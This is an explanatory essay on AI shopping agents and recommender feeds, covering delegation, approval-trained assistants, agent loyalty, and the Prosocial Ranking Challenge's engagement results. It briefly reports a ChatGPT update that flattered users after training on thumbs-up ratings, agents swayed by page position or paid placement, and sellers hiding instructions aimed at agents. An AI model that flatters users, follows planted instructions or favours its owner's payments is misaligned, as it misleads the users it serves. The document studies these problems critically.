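Researchers at Spotify consider three properties of a task in Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*. The user may or may not be able to state their preferences in advance, a machine may or may not be able to check the result, and a mistake may be cheap or expensive. Delegation works best with explicit preferences, checkable results and low stakes. These are some of their examples:

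| Task | Preferences can be stated | Result can be checked | Stakes | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Book a nonstop return flight under $500 | High | High | Low | High |
| Pick a family health insurance plan | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Prepare a morning news briefing | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Find a birthday gift for a sister | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
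| Choose what to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Plan a honeymoon in Japan | Low | Low | High | Minimal |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the researchers seem to have given little weight to the stakes. They allow an agent more freedom with a family's health insurance than with an evening's television, although a bad film wastes two hours at most. One could argue that the choice of a film is safer to delegate, because people can switch it off. In a sense, people already delegate this kind of decision to autoplay, and that is where the trouble with moreish content begins.

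In *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, Sun (2026) makes a similar distinction for a different reason. An agent can buy things for people because they want the result, but it can't watch or listen for them because the experience is the point.

If this is right, agents will first take over tasks where behaviour was already a good guide to preference, such as buying printer paper and regular groceries. The largest measured gaps between behaviour and preference are in political posts, replies and long sessions on video apps, where both papers predict that people will keep using the feed themselves. An agent could still help there by filtering, much as the value-ranking system re-orders a feed that X has chosen. But it can only filter or re-order what the platform supplies, so it can't help if the platform's retrieval stage has dropped everything the user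 would have liked.

### What the agent optimises

An agent has to turn a request into definite search criteria, which are another proxy for what the user wants. In Sun's example, a person wants a light laptop with a long battery life, and the agent searches for one that weighs less than 1.2 kg, has at least 16 hours of battery life and comes from one of three acceptable brands. This excludes a 1.25 kg laptop that the person would have loved. With a vaguer request, such as "a reliable laptop for work", the agent may buy the cheapest one with decent reviews and overlook preferences that the user never thought to mention. Sun suggests that the agent ask questions first, though many people don't know what they prefer until they see the options.

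Users can also give an agent conflicting instructions. In *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask which version of the user an assistant should serve when a momentary wish conflicts with a long-term goal. Suppose someone tells their agent on Sunday to block gossip videos after eleven at night, then asks for an exception at midnight on Tuesday. If the agent always follows the latest instruction, it will give in to momentary wishes as easily as a feed does, but if it refuses, it overrules an adult about their own evening. The user could settle this in advance by agreeing that changes to the rule take effect the next morning.

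Liu and colleagues suggest storing such instructions with their scope, duration and origin, so that users can see which ones they gave and which the agent inferred. This would make a wrong inference easier to find than in an embedding, but it would also put an unusually complete description of someone's life in one place.

### Approval as a proxy

Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of the assistants' answers. Approval is better than clicks in that users give it deliberately, but it can mislead in the same way. Shirali points out that the model of the tempted listener also applies to a language model that optimises human approval. For example, clients may like a therapy chatbot that validates whatever they feel, and keep talking to it, while this delays the progress they came for.

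This happened on a large scale in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Users in a small test before the release had seemed to like the update. The chatbot in Han and colleagues' experiment went wrong in much the same way when it learned to say goodbye too soon.

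Timing makes approval especially unreliable for agents that buy things. A user can rate a laptop recommendation as soon as they read it, but they learn that the fan is noisy a week later. An agent trained on immediate ratings learns to make choices that sound good. Asking again after a month or counting returns would be slower but closer to what the user cares about. Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose recording how often users override an agent's choice. A low rate could mean that the agent chooses well or that users have stopped checking.

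### Who owns the agent?

Sun defines agents as acting only for the user, but in practice an agent may also serve the company that runs it. A shop can offer its own assistant, and a company that runs a general assistant can sell placement in its answers. Liu and colleagues expect paid placement to matter more in assistants than in search, because an assistant may mention only one or two products and a paid suggestion in a conversation sounds like advice. They argue that sponsorship should be visible and should never override a limit the user has set.

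Even an honest agent can be biased in what it buys. In 2025, Besbes, Kanoria, Kumar and two colleagues tested for such biases by sending agents based on several companies' models into a mock online shop and varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. An item's position on the page affected the agents' choices, and different models favoured different positions. The agents tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to favour those that the shop endorsed. A product's sales could rise substantially when another model made small changes to its description to appeal to the agents.

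Sellers can therefore study these agents, as creators study a feed. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect sellers to inflate product data and hide instructions aimed at agents. An agent can check a battery's voltage against a specification, but the check proves little if the seller wrote the specification.

It is easier to test whether an agent is loyal to its user than whether it understands the user's taste. An auditor could give the agent the same request many times, offer it two equally good products, and change only which one pays the agent's owner. If the agent's choices change with the payment, it isn't working for the user. A single customer can't tell, because they see only one recommendation and not what the agent would have chosen without the payment.

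## What does it cost a platform to rank by something other than engagement?

Most remedies for misaligned feeds need the platform's cooperation. Better measurement may be enough to bring about some of them, but others would cost the platform money.

Platforms can best measure what a different ranking costs them, because they can test it on millions of people. They publish few of these tests, so a group of academics ran their own.

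### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month experiment with 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that sent each feed to the researchers' server, which could change it before it appeared on the screen. A control group kept the platform's usual ranking, and everyone else got one of five alternatives, three of which came from a contest between research teams.

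| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | User experience | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Bridging, less toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats or Republicans | −0.020 | −0.064 | +0.013 |
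| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Added news | Inserted news from 95 reliable sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.016 |
| All five | | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.003 |

The effects are in standard deviations, and those smaller than 0.027 were not statistically significant. The polarisation index combines people's feelings about each party with how comfortable they would be having friends from that party. The user experience index covers four questions, including whether people had recently learned something useful on the platform or seen something they considered bad for the world.

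Polarisation fell slightly, with the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrinking by about 1.5 points from an average of 40 on a 100-point scale. This gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades. Stray and colleagues compare their result with a fall of 2.1 points in an earlier experiment on X, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024).

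But users also reported a slightly worse experience, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. News can be depressing, and both rankings inserted posts from accounts users didn't follow. The researchers also did little testing with users beforehand, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. The experiment therefore measures what a platform gives up when it ranks for a social goal, not when it ranks by what users want.

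### Minutes lost and gained

The next table gives the change in minutes spent per day on each platform, and in likes, shares and other reactions per day.

| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 | +0.05 |
| Bridging, less toxic | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 | −0.06 | +0.19 |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 | +0.06 | +0.64 |
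| Diverse approval | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Added news | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.08 |

On Facebook and X, changes of at least 0.35 minutes were statistically significant. Stray and colleagues separately estimated the changes for all three platforms together, and of these, only the loss from diverse approval was statistically significant.

These numbers are large as percentages, but they look tiny because the extension recorded only about 8.5 minutes of use a day. The less toxic bridging feed cut time on Facebook by about 7% and raised it on X by about 16%. Meta, by contrast, reported a 0.03% rise in sessions as a success for its survey question about returning. Facebook's managers would find a 7% loss very hard to accept, even if X gained the time.

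The paper's headline figures for time may be unreliable. It reports a gain of 0.32 minutes on X for all five rankings together. But on every platform, the time figures for all five match those for the two bridging rankings alone to within 0.001 minutes, and the reaction counts match exactly, so one set is probably a mistake. A simple average of the five separate results gives a gain of 0.13 minutes on X and a loss of 0.29 minutes on Facebook.

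If X's own ranking had produced the most time possible on the site, an outside team with less data about each user shouldn't have been able to increase it. Four of the five rankings seemed to increase it, although two of those gains could be due to chance. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may be able to make improvements for society without losing money. They don't know why X differed from Facebook and Reddit. X may have been optimising for something other than time, or optimising for time badly.

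### What a browser extension can't measure

The experiment covered only the Chrome browser on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on phones. The extension couldn't measure whether people who spent less time on Facebook on desktop spent more on their phones. It also re-ranked only the first batch of posts, up to 50 at a time, and left adverts and uncaptioned photos and videos in place.

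That last limit has become more serious. *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (Prosocial Design Network, 2026) cites a court filing in which Meta said users spend only 7% of their time on Instagram and 17% of their time on Facebook on posts from friends or accounts they follow. Recommended videos take up most of the rest. Results from feeds of political posts may reveal little about a feed of short videos.

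Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and only 3,739 completed the final survey. Dropout rates were similar in every group, so the comparison is probably fair, but people willing to keep the extension for months may not be typical users.

Stray and colleagues expect that polarisation would fall further if a platform adopted one of these rankings, because the ranking would also apply on phones and creators would adapt to it. For the same reasons, time spent on Facebook could also fall further. The extension could not measure advertising revenue, which matters more to a company than time spent.

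### When a cleaner feed makes people feel worse

A company willing to pay for a better feed still has to work out what would make it better. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension to hide toxic posts and comments from some of 664 users for six weeks. Among those users, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

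People felt lonelier when toxic posts were hidden from their feeds, and the harm was greater for those who saw more posts from ordinary people than from large accounts. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect, so the cause was probably not just a shorter feed. People may still learn from a rude post what their friends are arguing about. The sample was small, and in the larger experiment, the feed that moved toxic posts down without hiding them had no measurable effect on well-being. Still, a company that judged the change by counting toxic posts would have recorded hiding them as a success.

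A ranking change's effects on users' lives are also much harder to measure than its effects on how much they use the platform. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which Stray co-wrote, ranking changes usually shift broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A company comparing one survey answer per person needs about 17,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations.

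Facebook decided to show more posts from friends and family partly because of its research on well-being, Fortune (2019) reported. But when the company surveyed 100,000 people in 2018, it found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. A manager who can measure the lost minutes precisely but can't detect the benefit has little reason to give up engagement.

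### Short-term losses and long-term gains

Some changes eventually show a benefit in the company's own figures. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* collects several cases from interviews, published papers and leaked documents.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by watch time as well as clicks (2012) | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
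| YouTube moves down "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality signals for a test group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Less overall activity after two years |

The quality signals in the Facebook test included penalties for clickbait and for websites that exist mainly to show adverts. Removing them increased activity at first, presumably because people click on clickbait. A company that judged the test after a month would have dropped the penalties and eventually lost activity.

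Companies often judge tests that early. According to the review, a typical launch test lasts one or two weeks, while teams may have separate goals that cover six to twelve months. To see how much a short test can miss, suppose 5% of a platform's users leave each month. A better feed reduces the time each remaining user spends by 2%, but also lowers the share who leave each month to 4.8%.

After two weeks, the company sees a 2% drop in time spent and only 0.1 percentage points more users remaining. The better feed doesn't catch up in total monthly use until the tenth month. Over users' entire stay, however, it produces about 2% more use, because the average stay rises from 20 months to nearly 21. If the monthly departure rate fell only to 4.9%, the gain and the loss would cancel out.

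Some alternatives to engagement ranking reduce how much people use a platform. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed, their time on the platform was down 3% after ten days and still falling. In a 2020 experiment, a similar change cut time by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. On Twitter, people in a long-running group with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

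These losses don't isolate the value of engagement ranking, because a chronological feed also removes the many quality signals that platforms normally combine with predicted engagement. In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Adding a quality signal to an existing formula seems to cause far smaller losses than replacing the formula with chronological order.

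Engagement isn't the same as revenue, and a worse feed can be more profitable, at least for a while. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes a leaked 2018 test in which Facebook almost completely switched off ranking for 0.05% of its users. Engagement fell and these users hid 50% more posts, but Facebook made more money from them as they scrolled.

### Why published tests may look too good

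Recent company papers usually report gains in both satisfaction and engagement, as with Meta's UTIS and Kuaishou's EASQ. These results may well be accurate, but they are a poor guide to what happens when a company tries to improve satisfaction, because companies choose which changes to launch and which to write about.

Suppose a company tests six changes that users like equally, and the changes alter time spent on the platform by −2%, −1%, −0.5%, +0.5%, +1% and +2%. The average effect is zero. If the company launches and publishes only the three that raise time spent, readers see an average gain of about 1.2%. They may conclude that satisfaction and engagement rise together, although the full set of tests shows no connection. Random error adds to this bias, because a change with no real effect is more likely to be launched if it happened to do well in its test.

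The selection can start before any test. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), a technology policy institute, notes that many companies tie employees' performance measures and incentives closely to engagement. An engineer whose bonus depends on this half-year's engagement has little reason to propose a feed whose benefits would appear in month ten.

Evidence of these costs has reached the public in ways that fit this account. The results for Facebook's quality signals and its unranked feed came from internal documents. A YouTube executive disclosed the platform's temporary loss of watch time when describing a decision that had already succeeded. But some companies do publish unflattering figures, such as the drop in time spent on the platform in the test by Zou and colleagues. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar results remain unpublished, so the size of the bias is unknown.

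Outside researchers can avoid this bias by committing to their outcomes in advance. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes before the experiment, which is partly why readers know about the worse user experience and the lack of any effect on well-being. They departed from the plan in places. For example, a software fault prevented them from calculating reactions per post viewed, so they reported total reactions instead.

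A joint study can go further because the company can change its real ranking, including on phones. Such cooperation is rare, as Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, point out. WIRED's *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better* describes one attempt, a study that academics planned with Meta for Facebook users who agreed to take part:

1. For three months, the researchers repeatedly ask participants about good experiences on Facebook, such as spending time with friends or getting useful advice.
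2. They build a model of how each participant's answers relate to the sources and topics in their feed.
3. They run the experiment again, and the feed now favours the content that the model expects to lead to the best answers over time.

This would test whether a platform can rank by people's repeated judgements of their experience over months, which the shorter company experiments did not test. To limit selective publication, the contract also forbids Meta to alter or delay the scientific paper except to protect privacy or confidential information, and it allows the researchers to explain why if the project stops. Meta pays the University of Toronto to manage the academic side but doesn't pay the outside researchers.

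The article appeared before the experiment began, and it warns that either side could still derail the project. The article is therefore evidence of what a company will agree to, but not of how well the new feed works. Few research groups could do the same, because designing the central experiment took more than a year.

### Do retention and subscriptions solve the problem?

A company that wants to last has a good reason to care about more than today's clicks. YouTube's and Facebook's experience suggests that a worse feed can eventually drive users away, and advertisers can't reach people who have left. For clickbait and similar content, the main obstacle may therefore be that companies don't run tests long enough to find that a better feed is also in their own interest.

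Subscriptions strengthen the incentive to rank by what users value. A subscriber who watches for three hours pays the same fee as one who watches for one, so the company gains nothing directly from the extra two hours. It has to persuade the subscriber that the service is worth renewing. But a company may use viewing time to predict who will cancel, which makes engagement a proxy for satisfaction again. It also collects fees from people who have forgotten to cancel, and those payments are not evidence of satisfaction.

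Neither incentive rewards a platform for benefits that go to other people. If a feed makes its users slightly less hostile to their political opponents, the opponents benefit too, but they don't pay the platform for it. In the five-ranking experiment, the users themselves reported a slightly worse experience, so a company can't expect to recover the cost of that kind of change through better retention.

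MySky, an opt-in feed on the social network Bluesky, ranks posts partly by whether they are constructive. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that it had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026. This shows some demand, but people who look for a constructive feed are probably not typical of those who use the default one.

### What the law requires

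The EU's Digital Services Act regulates ranking but does not specify what companies must optimise. Platforms must explain their recommender's main parameters, and the largest must also offer an option without profiling. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to mental well-being and public debate, and they may do this by changing the recommender. A company can therefore keep maximising engagement if it deals adequately with these risks.

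An option without profiling may also change little if users have to find it. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. Defaults strongly affect whether people use such settings. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a court case, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to switch this on, but 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default.

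KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes stronger rules. Platforms would have to publish the weights in their value formulas and the measures they use to judge the teams that design recommenders. They would also have to run experiments, lasting at least twelve months, that withhold the year's changes from some users, and publish the results. The results would show whether the changes had helped users overall, including any the company would rather not discuss, but they would not reveal improvements that the company tested and decided not to launch.
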